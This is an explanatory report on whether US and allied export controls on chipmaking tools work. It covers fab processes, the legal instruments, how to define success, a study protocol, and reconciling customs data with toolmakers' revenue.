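# Do semiconductor export controls work, and should they extend to atomic layer etching tools?

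## How chips are made and how the tools are controlled

Semiconductor export controls are government restrictions on the sale of chips and chipmaking tools (the machines that process silicon wafers into chips) to particular countries or companies, or for particular uses. Since 2019 the United States, the Netherlands and Japan have used them to stop China from buying the most advanced tools. The American case is mainly military. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023), the office of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export rules, argued that advanced chips are critical to new weapons, military artificial intelligence (AI) and high-tech surveillance, so controls should cover the tools essential to making them.

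Analysts disagree about the results. IAPS's *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls* calls the tool controls "highly effective", with some gaps, and puts China's output of AI chips in 2026 at 1–2% of what US companies produce. *Slaying Self-Reliance*, Rhodium Group's analysis of the US rules of December 2024, concluded that American controls had so far accelerated China's state-backed effort to build its own supply chain. Both claims could be true, because China may make few AI chips now and still make its own tools later. Testing either claim requires knowing what the machines do and what each rule forbids.

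### One loop through the fab

A fab is a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers. A new one costs $10–20 billion. IAPS attributes 70–80% of that to tools, which range from $5–10 million to nearly $400 million each. Some fab owners, such as Intel and Samsung, also design their own chips. Others are foundries, which manufacture chips under contract for other companies, many of which own no fab, according to ASML's *How microchips are made*. China's largest foundry is SMIC, whose most important customer for advanced chips is Huawei.

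Work on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, starts with deposition. A machine adds a thin film of material, often by letting gases react on the wafer's surface. A second machine spreads a light-sensitive coating, the photoresist, over the film. Next, a lithography scanner shines light through a patterned plate, the mask, to print one layer of the circuit onto the photoresist. A developing liquid then washes away either the exposed or the unexposed parts, leaving a stencil.

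Etching transfers the pattern into the film. An etching tool usually exposes the wafer to a plasma, an electrically charged gas, which removes the film wherever the photoresist doesn't cover it. On some passes, an ion implanter then fires charged atoms, such as boron or phosphorus, into the silicon to change how it conducts. Cleaning tools strip the remaining photoresist and rinse off residue, and inspection tools look for defects and measure whether the new lines are the right width and line up with the layer beneath. The wafer then goes back for another film.

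An advanced chip goes through this loop many times. Each patterned layer needs its own mask, as Electronics360 notes in *Fundamentals of lithography* (2022), and IAPS counts hundreds of process steps on dozens of different machines. Small errors therefore compound. If every step ruins one chip in a thousand, about 61% of the chips still work after 500 steps (0.999 to the power of 500) and about 50% after 700. The share of working chips on a wafer, called the yield, largely determines whether a difficult process is worth running.

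### Nodes, light and multi-patterning

The industry calls each generation of chip manufacturing a node and gives it a number, such as 28 nm or 7 nm. The numbers once matched a length on the chip but no longer do. In a typical 7 nm process, the finest wires repeat about every 40 nm. Each manufacturer chooses its own node numbers, so one company's 7 nm may be closer to another's 10 nm, and researchers who sort fabs by node are relying on the manufacturers' own labels.

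What a scanner can print depends on the wavelength of its light. The usual approximation is

half-pitch = k₁ × λ ÷ NA

where the half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next, λ is the wavelength, NA is a measure of how wide a cone of light the optics collect, and k₁ is a factor for the quality of the process, which cannot fall below 0.25 in a single exposure. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion scanners use 193 nm light and a film of water between lens and wafer, which raises NA to 1.35. Their theoretical limit is about 36 nm. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners use 13.5 nm light, and with an NA of 0.33 the limit drops to about 10 nm. Production machines come fairly close, at roughly 38 nm and 13 nm. Wires that repeat every 40 nm have a half-pitch of 20 nm, so an EUV scanner can print them in one exposure and a DUV scanner cannot.

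A fab without EUV can still make those wires by multi-patterning, which builds one fine pattern out of several coarser steps. In the most common form, the scanner prints lines that repeat every 80 nm. A deposition tool lays an even film over the tops and sides of the lines and the floor between them. An etching tool then cuts straight down, removing the film from the flat surfaces and leaving thin walls on the sides of each line. Another etch removes the original lines, leaving two walls for each one, so the pattern now repeats every 40 nm. The fab etches this finer pattern into the layer below and uses further exposures to cut the walls where the circuit needs gaps. A second round of deposition and etching would reduce the repeat to 20 nm. This sequence of even coating and downward etching is common in chipmaking. SFA Oxford, a consultancy, describes fabs using it to insulate the gate of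 an advanced transistor.

Making advanced chips with older scanners takes more steps and more machine time, and creates more chances of error. Industry insiders put the yield at about 40%, compared with the usual 80%, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. This is an informal estimate, and chipmakers seldom publish their yields. If it is right, a Chinese fab must start twice as many wafers as a competitor to get the same number of working chips, and do more work on each wafer. David Dai of the broker Bernstein told the paper that China's chipmakers "are not able to shrink any more" with the tools they have.

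Multi-patterning also shifts work from lithography scanners to deposition and etching tools. In the example, the scanner prints nothing finer than 80 nm, and deposition and etching produce the finer pattern. Controls on EUV scanners therefore make good etching and deposition tools more valuable to China, which is the basis for much of the argument for extending the controls beyond lithography.

### Who makes the tools

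The Dutch company ASML dominates lithography and is the only maker of EUV scanners. According to IAPS, bringing the technology to market took €6 billion and 17 years of research. Three American firms lead in other types of equipment. Applied Materials sells deposition, etching and implantation tools, Lam Research concentrates on etching and deposition, and KLA concentrates on inspection and measurement. Japan's largest toolmaker, Tokyo Electron, competes with Applied Materials and Lam in etching and deposition, and most of the world's advanced fabs use its machines to coat and develop photoresist.

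China's two leading toolmakers are AMEC, best known for etching, and Naura, which makes deposition, etching and cleaning tools. Naura's revenue passed $1 billion in two of the four quarters before December 2024. Rhodium Group judged at the time that both companies were still well behind the leading edge in the kinds of tool they sold.

This concentration gives the controls their leverage and explains why the United States has worked so hard to get its allies to join them. EUV is a chokepoint, an input that advanced chips need and only a few allied countries supply, and the Dutch government can restrict its export alone. But a US ban on Lam's etching machines achieves little if a Chinese fab can order an equivalent from Japan.

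### The legal instruments

The oldest instrument is the list-based control, which requires a licence to export a described item, whoever the buyer is. Western governments listed chipmaking tools during the Cold War, and in 1996 the controls moved to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of more than forty states that agrees common lists of sensitive goods. Wassenaar works by consensus and Russia is a member, so it is hard to add items. The Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged in 2023 that it was imposing controls on tools without waiting for a Wassenaar decision.

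On the US list, entry 3B001 covers machines that make chips and 3B002 covers test and inspection equipment. Each paragraph describes a technical capability, and a few words can decide which machines need a licence. The October 2022 version covered tools "capable of" filling gaps with cobalt or tungsten while leaving no void wider than 3 nm. A commenter objected that fabs had used this kind of tungsten deposition for more than two decades, since the 90 nm node, and the Bureau narrowed the paragraph to equipment designed for more specific processes. Another commenter noted that the rule covered cobalt plating that uses an electric current but omitted a chemical method with the same result, and the Bureau added that method. The entries now apply to China, Macau and, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, 21 other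 countries under a US arms embargo.

The Entity List names organisations to which exports need a licence, even for items that could otherwise go to China freely. SMIC has been on it since 2020, according to the compliance firm Kharon. The list's weakness is that it covers only the companies it names. Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) reports that CXMT, a leading Chinese memory maker, was still free to buy American tools because the Bureau had never listed it, and that some firms restructured to escape a listing. In September 2025 the Bureau tried to close part of this gap with the Affiliates Rule, which extends the restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by listed organisations. The Bureau suspended the rule within two months, during trade talks with China, and Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User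 Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension until 10 January 2027.

End-use rules depend on what the buyer will do with the machine. An exporter needs a licence for an otherwise unrestricted item if it knows, or has reason to know, that the item will help make "advanced-node" chips in China or help Chinese firms develop their own chipmaking tools. The Bureau's definition of advanced-node includes logic chips at 16 or 14 nm and below and flash memory with 128 layers or more. For working memory (DRAM), the Bureau used an 18 nm half-pitch until it changed the test in December 2024.

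Many tools work equally well for old and new nodes, which makes the controls hard to enforce. Rhodium Group describes Chinese fabs that put a nominally older production line beside an advanced one and connected the two with a "wafer bridge", so that tools bought for the older line could be used for the advanced one. The December 2024 rules treat such a physical connection as a warning sign that the seller must resolve before shipping. Checking is difficult because US officials need the Chinese authorities' permission to inspect a site.

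Since October 2022, US persons (citizens, permanent residents and companies) have needed a licence to support the development or production of advanced-node chips in China, even when no American product is involved. The rule affects toolmakers because they typically keep staff at the customer's fab to help run the equipment. In 2023 the Bureau narrowed the limit for Americans who work for companies based in the United States or close allies. One commenter complained that allied governments had not placed a similar limit on their own nationals. According to Rhodium, some US toolmakers had set up subsidiaries in Singapore and Malaysia under non-American managers to keep selling.

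The foreign direct product rule closes some of those routes by extending US licensing to goods made abroad with US technology, software or parts. The United States used it against Huawei in 2020, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) created two versions for chipmaking tools. One covers a short list of advanced tools bound for China or another embargoed country. The other covers a much wider range of tools and parts, but only for organisations specially marked on the Entity List. There were sixteen of these at the start, all with ties to Huawei or SMIC.

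Under both versions a foreign tool falls under US law if it meets any one of three conditions:

- It is the direct product of specified US technology or software.
- It comes from a plant whose major equipment is itself such a product.
- It contains a component, such as a chip, from a plant of that kind.

The third condition is very broad. American machines are so common in the world's fabs that the Bureau tells exporters to presume any chip comes from a plant with at least one of them, and nearly every modern tool contains a chip. A case outside chipmaking illustrates the effect. In June 2026 the German company Bosch was penalized about $36 million over sensors and software from its German subsidiaries that went to Huawei. The reason was that equipment in the plants derived from US technology, as Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026)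 recounts.

Washington has used this reach mostly to press other governments to adopt similar controls. It largely exempts exports from Japan, the Netherlands and other listed partners from the tool rules, expecting these governments to run comparable controls themselves. South Korea and Singapore can earn an exemption by adopting equivalent controls. Rhodium expected that Germany might lose its exemption if it kept resisting alignment.

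All these instruments create a licence requirement, which amounts to a ban only if officials refuse the licences. They normally refuse under a presumption of denial, while case-by-case review has them weigh each application on its facts. The review standard can matter more than the list itself. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) reports that the Bureau opened the way to sales of some AI chips in January 2026 by moving them from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, with the licence requirement still in place. For tools, most of the Chinese firms that the Bureau added to the Entity List in December 2024 face a presumption of denial. The sixteen marked organisations can receive case-by-case review where a foreign tool that needs no US licence does the same job, unless their own entry sets a stricter standard, as several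 SMIC entries do. Studying the effect of a control therefore requires the record of approvals as well as the text of the rule.

### The rules in order

| Date | Government | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Netherlands | Blocks sales of EUV scanners to China after US persuasion |
| October 2022 | United States | Adds a list entry for advanced chipmaking tools, end-use rules and limits on US persons |
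| July 2023 | Japan | Requires licences for 23 further kinds of chipmaking tool |
| September 2023 | Netherlands | Requires licences for the most capable DUV immersion scanners and some deposition tools |
| October 2023 (in force 17 November) | United States | Adds more tools, moves them into entries 3B001 and 3B002 and widens the list of destinations |
| December 2024 (in force 2 December, with most tool changes binding from 31 December) | United States | Adds two foreign direct product rules, a new entry for tools that serve both old and advanced nodes, and 140 organisations on the Entity List |

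The gaps between the dates in the table matter for a study because a rise in tool imports just before a rule takes effect may be a result of the rule. Nearly a year passed between the US rules of October 2022 and the Dutch licence requirement for DUV scanners, and Chinese fabs could anticipate the requirement throughout. The Congressional Research Service points out that slow rule-making and temporary licences give Chinese firms time to stockpile.

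Smaller measures came between these dates. In September 2024, for example, a US rule placed worldwide controls on certain advanced chipmaking tools and on technology for gate-all-around transistors, whose gates surround thin sheets of silicon. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg summarise the rule in *New Export Controls on Advanced Technologies*.

The US appears to have issued no substantive rule on tools after December 2024, at least up to early December 2026. Miller & Chevalier's list of the Bureau's main actions from January 2025 to July 2026 covers AI chips, affiliates, enforcement and unrelated matters such as drones and Syria. The next large rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, covers remote access to AI chips in data centres and the design and fabrication of advanced chips. Neither Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) nor Holland &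 Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists a change to the tool entries among the rule's main provisions.

The Bureau has tightened access to tools in other ways. At the end of 2025 it withdrew the standing permission that had let Samsung and SK Hynix, the two large South Korean memory makers, bring American equipment into their fabs in China without individual licences. In February 2026 Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million over unlicensed shipments of tools, assembled and tested in South Korea, to a customer that had been placed on the Entity List. FDD (2026) reported that in April 2026 the Commerce Department sent letters telling Lam, Applied Materials and KLA to halt sales to Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry.

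Such letters bind only the companies that receive them, and the government need not publish them. A researcher who dates the controls only from official rules would find no change in 2025 and 2026, even though Hua Hong's supply of some American tools changed abruptly partway through that period. Congress may make a much larger change by passing the MATCH Act, a bill that would extend the controls to most of the remaining DUV scanners and press allies to follow.

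## Deciding what an effective control would achieve

Whether the controls work depends on what they are meant to achieve. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) assessed them against three outcomes. It found that limits on tool sales had significantly slowed China's chipmaking, and that the controls had kept Chinese companies almost entirely out of the market for AI computing abroad. But it found that they hadn't seriously slowed improvements in Chinese AI models.

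### Official aims and added ones

The Bureau of Industry and Security has stated its aim several times, in different words. In *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (October 2022), it promised to restrict China's ability to buy and make "certain high-end chips used in military applications". A year later it described the aim as restricting China's military modernisation and ability to violate human rights. It also accepted that the controls should interfere with trade no more than necessary and should not diminish US technology leadership.

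The aim had grown by the time the Bureau of Industry and Security published *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024), which names two "primary objectives": slowing China's development of AI that could change warfare, and impairing its development of an indigenous semiconductor ecosystem. The second objective changes what counts as evidence, because the growth of a Chinese toolmaker that sells only to fabs making old-node chips now counts against the controls, whereas it hardly mattered under the 2022 wording.

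By January 2026 the emphasis had moved to the US position relative to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which opened the way to sales of Nvidia's H200 AI chip, refers to maintaining US "technological superiority" and keeping China's computing capability from exceeding America's. Jeffrey Kessler, the Bureau's head, said in the announcement (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) that the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The US can keep a lead over China even while China's capability grows every year.

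Analysts add further aims. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* lists three, which it attributes to Greg Allen, also of CSIS. They are to cut off China's access to high-end chips, stop it from making its own, and stop its toolmakers from developing advanced machines with Western components. Slower fab construction is another possible aim. In February 2023, SMIC warned that mass production at a new $7.6 billion plant might slip by one or two quarters because it could not secure key equipment, according to CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger*. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) describes the aim of the chip controls as slowing Chinese AI and gaining time for the United States.

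An older policy aimed both to preserve the American lead and to keep China dependent. According to the Hinrich Foundation's *Chipping away at global semiconductor supply chains*, the United States tried to keep China one or two generations behind while selling it older technology. The sales paid for American research and gave China less reason to develop alternatives. Asia Society's *America's Technology Siege Is Working* reports that supporters of looser chip controls now make a similar case. They want to keep Chinese developers on Nvidia's software so that those developers don't move to Huawei's chips.

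China's government sees the aim of the controls differently. In Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026), a foreign ministry spokesperson accuses the United States of suppressing China's high-tech industries. A study could examine that claim too by measuring the harm to Chinese chipmakers with no military connection.

These aims can conflict. Selling H200s may keep Chinese developers dependent on Nvidia, but it also gives them more computing power. AI Frontiers argues that Chinese companies still want American chips because tool controls prevent SMIC from making enough substitutes. Those controls also give SMIC a reason to buy Chinese tools. A study that measures dependence must therefore specify whether it means dependence on foreign chips or on foreign tools.

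### From the rule to the result

A control on an etching machine can affect a weapon or an economy only through a long series of steps. For each step, the table lists something to measure, the expected lag and a way the effect could be weakened. The lags are rough judgements based on how the industry normally works, and a study should replace them with figures for its own tools and fabs.

| Link | What to measure | Typical lag from the previous link | How the link can break |
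|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Items, buyers and countries covered | None for the first government, up to a year or more for allies | Sellers redesign the product, or the government suspends the rule |
| Licence decisions | Share of applications approved, by value | Weeks to months | Officials approve most sales |
| Shipments | Tools delivered, by type and origin | Months to a year | Buyers stockpile early or order through another country |
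| Installed tools | Working tools in identified fabs | Several months | The first buyer resells the tool |
| Wafer capacity | Advanced-node wafers a month | One to two years | Chinese tools fill the gap |
| Working chips | Good chips a year | About three months per wafer, longer for yield to improve | Yield rises, or foreign fabs supply the chips |
| AI computing power | Computing capacity in use | Months to a year | Companies smuggle chips or rent computing abroad |
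| Military or economic capability | Performance of fielded systems, or productivity | Years | Few chips are enough, or better software replaces hardware |

The lags between shipping a tool and producing chips with it add up to roughly two years, so a study that looks for a drop in chip output six months after a rule will mostly measure the effects of earlier purchases.

The first link can break when a supplier redesigns a product to fall below a control's threshold. The October 2022 rule covered AI chips that exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* recounts that Nvidia then made versions for China that transferred data at 400 and 300 gigabytes a second, and that the United States brought them under control in 2023.

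Neither a licence requirement nor an approved licence shows whether products reached China. *Balancing the Ledger* quotes observers who complained that the United States was granting licences "like they're candy". But even with approval, a sale may not follow. Eye on China's newsletter *Where Are They Now* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in April 2026 that Nvidia had sold no H200s to China because Beijing had not let companies buy them. If this account is right, it would be a mistake to attribute the missing shipments to the American control rather than to Beijing.

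Resale creates a different problem. One commenter warned the Bureau that a Chinese foundry might buy a production line and then sell part or all of it to a maker of military products. The Bureau replied that such transfers already require authorisation and that toolmakers' staff are usually on site. A researcher who sorts shipments by their first buyer would still miss any transfer that escaped notice.

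Tools are nevertheless easier to control than chips. *The Limits of Chip Export Controls* points out that manufacturers make tools in small lots and that the machines are heavy and difficult to move, install and maintain. Chips are small and made in the millions. Huawei reportedly used shell companies to obtain about 2 million dies, the bare pieces of silicon inside a processor, from the Taiwanese foundry TSMC. Huawei's newer AI processors use two dies each, so that is enough for about a million of them. Lutnick told Congress that Huawei would make only 200,000 AI chips in 2025. Any processors made from the TSMC dies result from a failure to police orders in Taiwan and are not evidence that the tool controls failed.

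Chinese companies can also get computing power without importing chips. They train models in data centres in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand, according to *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). The November 2026 rule is meant to stop this by requiring a licence for advanced chips bound for data centres that rent Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026).

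A favorable statistic may measure the wrong thing. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* attributes 96% of the world's AI computing capacity in late 2025 to US firms, but it classifies capacity by the company behind the chip, so an Nvidia chip in Shanghai counts as American. Counting chips by owner can also mislead, since media reports cited by AI Frontiers suggested that up to 80% of China's AI chips might be unused.

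### Why the last link is the weakest

The Bureau argues that advanced computing improves military decisions, planning and logistics, and can be used in radar, electronic warfare and jamming. These uses explain why chips matter to an army but don't establish how many it needs.

Suppose China makes 200,000 AI chips a year and its armed forces need 10,000. A control that cuts production by 90% still leaves 20,000, twice what the armed forces need, and civilian companies absorb the whole loss. These numbers are invented, but *Balancing the Ledger* reports that Chinese military institutions bought Nvidia's best chips in small batches after the export ban, and such batches may be enough to run existing models.

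The argument changes if military power depends on training the largest models, because that takes far more chips. The Bureau also points to China's policy of Military-Civil Fusion, which makes it hard to separate commercial companies from the armed forces. If the armed forces can use models that civilian companies train, a shortage of civilian computing is also a military shortage. Whether the official aim is achievable therefore depends partly on which military uses matter most, which can't be determined from chip counts.

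Software weakens the link further. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a model at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, for $5.6 million. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) says this challenged assumptions about the resources that frontier AI requires. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) examined the published code of a large model that Tencent, another Chinese company, had trained on Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip that the United States still allowed. Tencent used lower-precision arithmetic, which can make training up to 2.5 times faster on suitable chips, and split the model across many processors. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argues that the controls may be accelerating Chinese AI by pushing engineers to use computing more efficiently.

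That evidence is weaker than it appears. The H20 was a capable chip with more memory than the common version of Nvidia's unrestricted H100, so Tencent's success shows that the threshold was generous, but not what Tencent would have done without good chips. American companies can also adopt the same methods. If one side has ten times the hardware and both sides double their efficiency, the ratio is still ten to one. Better software defeats a control meant to keep China below a fixed level of capability, but it may not defeat one meant to preserve a lead.

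Tests of model quality can also miss an effect of export controls, because a company short of computing power can match its rivals on a benchmark and still serve fewer customers. DeepSeek restricted access to its service after releasing its R1 model in early 2025, and AI Frontiers infers that it lacked the computing power to serve everyone.

A study of a control on chipmaking tools should therefore take its main outcome from the middle of the table, which covers installed tools, wafer capacity and working chips. Researchers can argue separately about what fewer chips would mean for military power, because including that argument in the measurement would hide the study's largest uncertainty.

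### Denial, delay and higher cost

A study also needs a standard of success. One standard is complete denial, which means China never gets the capability. FDD's *Why Export Controls Work* (2025) supports this standard, arguing that the United States should deny China the technology it wants for its military. Another is delay, which means China gets the capability later. RealClearWorld's *The Limits of U.S. Export Controls on China* (2025) adds that the delay must be significant and give the United States time to strengthen its own lead. A third is cost, which means China can have the capability but must pay more for each chip.

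Huawei's 2023 phone, the Mate 60 Pro, shows how much the choice matters. It contained a 7 nm chip that SMIC reportedly made with DUV scanners, four years after the United States restricted Huawei's access to American technology. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, called Huawei's success "disturbing".

The controls had failed if their aim was to deny China 7 nm chips, but they were still working if the aim was to deny it 2 nm and 3 nm chips. *Balancing the Ledger* argued that the ban on EUV scanners should in principle keep those two nodes out of China's reach.

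Delay is harder to judge. TSMC had mass-produced 7 nm chips since 2018, so SMIC was about five years behind. But SMIC had also trailed TSMC before the controls, so working out how much of the gap they caused requires an estimate of what would have happened without them. AI Frontiers argues that SMIC would have received its first EUV scanner in 2019, bought many more and probably become the second-largest maker of advanced AI chips. The delay is large compared with that scenario, but the scenario assumes that SMIC would have mastered a difficult machine quickly. The delay may also shrink. In October 2023 Burn J. Lin, a former vice president of TSMC, predicted that SMIC could reach 5 nm with the machines it already had.

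The controls probably succeed in raising China's chipmaking costs, if the insiders' low estimate of Chinese yields is roughly right. But a company with cheap state capital may make the chips anyway. Higher costs help the military aim only if they reduce the number of chips China makes or the money it can spend elsewhere.

The phone is evidence about some export controls, but it can't show whether the Dutch licence requirement for the most capable DUV scanners works. That requirement began only in September 2023, just after the phone went on sale, so SMIC had already acquired the foreign machines it used to make the chip.

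Even officials who judge the controls only by how much they delay China need to decide how long a delay would count as success. *The Limits of Chip Export Controls* concluded that the controls had "briefly set back" China's efforts, which would satisfy an official who wanted a one-year delay but not one who wanted ten years. Raimondo spoke of achieving much of the policy's vision in "five or six years". The International Center for Law & Economics' *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* ties the answer to when transformative AI arrives. If it arrives within two or three years, a short delay may be valuable. If it takes a decade, China may become self-sufficient first, and the controls would have hastened its independence.

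### A one-page study protocol

Researchers should fix these choices before they see the data, preferably in a dated public document. Otherwise, if chip output rises, defenders of the controls can switch to cost as the measure, while critics can cite a single phone as evidence of failure even after a long delay. Much of the evidence on rules already in force is public, so nobody can be fully blind to it. A rule that hasn't yet taken effect offers a cleaner test. The example below supposes that Congress passes the MATCH Act and allies follow it, and uses illustrative thresholds.

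| Item | Decision made in advance |
|---|---|
| Control | Ban on sales to China of most remaining DUV immersion scanners |
| Aim and standard | Slow China's production of AI chips by at least one year |
| Main outcome | The date when Chinese fabs' yearly output of working AI dies reaches three times its starting level, excluding dies made abroad |
| Starting level | Output in the last full year before buyers could reasonably expect the ban |
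| Counterfactual | A forecast of the same output with the existing controls unchanged, published before the ban takes effect |
| Early checks | Licences, scanner shipments and installed scanners; if these don't fall, the ban was never properly applied |
| Horizon | Shipments after one year, chip output after three and five years |
| Failure | The whole uncertainty range for the delay lies below one year |
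| Success | The whole range lies at or above one year |
| No verdict | The range extends to both sides of one year |

If output hasn't tripled after five years, the researchers can report only a minimum delay, which is the time since the forecast date for tripling. They should also publish the forecast's error range, because they can't reliably detect a one-year delay using a forecast that could be wrong by two years.

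## Finding data on exports, installed tools and fab capacity

No public dataset lists the machines in each Chinese fab. Researchers have to piece the list together from customs records, company accounts, industry surveys and some physical evidence. Most of these sources exist for other purposes, and they can differ widely on the same trade.

### Customs records

Nearly every country classifies traded goods under the Harmonized System, a set of six-digit codes. Chipmaking tools fall mainly under heading 8486. Code 8486.20 covers machines for making chips, 8486.30 covers machines for making flat-panel displays, and 8486.90 covers parts. UN Comtrade, the United Nations trade database, offers monthly figures. *Throwing sand in the chips*, a European Commission working paper (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), uses them to track exports from seven economies between January 2017 and August 2024.

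Some optical inspection equipment falls under headings 9011 and 9030–9031, so a search limited to 8486 misses part of what a company like KLA sells. Bonnet and colleagues tracked 17 equipment codes and matched the US controls of October 2022 to five of them, but each of those five also contains machines that the rule did not restrict. Their data also end at different times for different countries, in December 2023 for South Korea and March 2024 for Singapore.

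Customs tables also don't list the manufacturer. A machine that Lam Research builds in Malaysia enters China as a Malaysian product, which is the main reason trade data and company accounts give different figures for American companies' sales there.

### Why $2 billion and $19 billion can both be right

China's direct imports of chipmaking tools from the United States fell by more than 34% in 2025, to about $2 billion, according to a Nikkei Asia analysis of Chinese customs data republished by KrASIA as *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia*. The same article puts the combined China revenue of Applied Materials, Lam and KLA at nearly $19 billion in fiscal 2025.

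The companies' own figures support the larger number. Applied Materials (2025) reported $8.53 billion from China. Lam's annual report gives $6.21 billion (reproduced in edgar.tools' *Segment, Geographic Information, and Major Customers*), and KLA's gives $4.04 billion (reproduced in edgar.tools' *Segment Reporting and Geographic Information*). The total is $18.8 billion.

Factories in Southeast Asia account for much of the difference. China imported $5.7 billion of tools from Singapore in 2025 and $3.4 billion from Malaysia. Charles Shi, an analyst at Needham, told Nikkei that imports from the region rose mainly because American toolmakers had expanded production there. Lam's largest factory is in Penang, and Applied opened a $450 million plant in Singapore in 2024, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Chinese chipmakers made record profit in 2025, despite slipping margins*.

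Services explain another part of the gap, because companies count maintenance contracts and engineers' time as revenue, while customs officers record only goods. Services brought in 23% of Applied's worldwide revenue and 22% of KLA's, and Lam's customer-support business brought in 38% of Lam's. If these shares also held in China, services and support there would come to about $5.1 billion.

| Step | Billions of dollars |
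|---|---|
| China revenue of the three companies | 18.8 |
| Less direct imports from the United States | −2.0 |
| Less all imports from Singapore and Malaysia | −9.1 |
| Less services and support, at worldwide shares | −5.1 |
| Unexplained | 2.6 |

The last two deductions are probably too large. Other toolmakers also ship from Singapore and Malaysia. edgar.tools' *Revenue* explains that Lam's support revenue includes spare parts, upgrades and older types of machines, which all cross the border as goods. If only half of the $5.1 billion is for services, the unexplained part grows to about $5 billion.

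A remainder of that size has ordinary explanations and isn't evidence of smuggling. KLA has factories in Germany, Israel and China, and machines made in the Chinese factory would reach Chinese customers without appearing as imports. Applied has shipped tools from South Korea, and its China revenue may include some of the $1.06 billion of display equipment it sold worldwide. Spare parts such as pumps and valves often have their own tariff headings. Public data can't show how much each of these contributes.

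The comparison is less exact because the customs figures cover calendar 2025, whereas Lam's and KLA's fiscal years ended in June and Applied's in October. Matching the periods wouldn't necessarily narrow the gap. Stock Analysis' *Lam Research Corporation (LRCX)* puts Lam's China revenue for the twelve months to September 2025 at $6.93 billion, so moving the window by one quarter adds $0.7 billion to the company-reported revenue.

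A machine can also cross the border in one quarter and be recorded as revenue in another. Lam Research counts machines shipped to customers in Japan as its own inventory until the customer accepts them. At the end of June 2025, it expected about $342 million of revenue from such shipments, down from $587 million three months earlier. Any contract with a Chinese customer on similar terms would also delay revenue until after the machine had shipped.

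The two sources also show different trends. The three companies' China revenue fell 9%, from $20.6 billion in fiscal 2024 to $18.8 billion in fiscal 2025, while direct US shipments fell 34%. A researcher who relied on the shipment data would greatly overstate how much American equipment China had lost.

Company revenue is also an imperfect measure of sales to Chinese companies, because it is classified by location rather than by the buyer's nationality. Lam uses the location of the customer's facility and KLA uses the shipping destination, so both count sales to a South Korean company's fab in China as Chinese. Counterpoint Research's *Lam Research Posts Record FY 2025 Revenue Driven by Strong Systems Sales* reports that when China's share of Lam's revenue rose to 35% in the June quarter of 2025, Lam's chief executive, Timothy Archer, pointed to rising investment by multinational customers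 there.

### Industry totals and market shares

SEMI, the chip industry's trade association, compiles monthly equipment billings from its members and members of its Japanese counterpart. The full report covers seven regions and more than 22 types of equipment. SEMI (2026) put equipment spending in China at $49.3 billion in 2025, almost unchanged from 2024, out of $135.1 billion worldwide.

SEMI's total includes both wafer-processing and test equipment, so it can stay flat even when sales of each change a lot. In the year to March 2026, the combined China sales of three Japanese makers of wafer-processing tools fell by nearly 20%, while those of Advantest, which makes test equipment, rose by about 20%, according to 华侨网's *历史首次，日本五大芯片制造设备制造商对华销售额下降10%* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of another Nikkei article. A study of fabs should therefore use only the wafer-processing part of SEMI's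 total.

Researchers should also check that two figures cover the same things before dividing one by the other. A congressional investigation found that five leading toolmakers sold $38 billion to China in 2024. ARY News' *US lawmakers call for broader ban on chipmaking tool sales to China* describes this as purchases of equipment, but Caixin Global's *US House Panel Urges Tighter Curbs on Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2025) describes it as products and services. Dividing the $38 billion by SEMI's total for China that year suggests that the five companies had 77% of the market, which is too high if the $38 billion includes services and SEMI's total doesn't.

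The investigation found that restricted Chinese entities accounted for 45% of the five companies' revenue from mainland China between 2022 and 2024. This may be its most useful number for a study of export controls, and customs tables and SEMI billings can't provide it because they don't identify buyers.

Commercial databases give more detail on the types of tool. TechInsights' *WFE Market Share Summary* describes one that gives registered users quarterly and annual figures for each segment. TechInsights supplements the revenue that companies report with public information and modelling. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, used TechInsights data to calculate national market shares, but warns that the data have limits. They don't record where each sale took place, so they can't show who supplies Chinese fabs. They also omit tools that a conglomerate builds only for itself, a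 serious gap if a Chinese chipmaker starts making its own machines.

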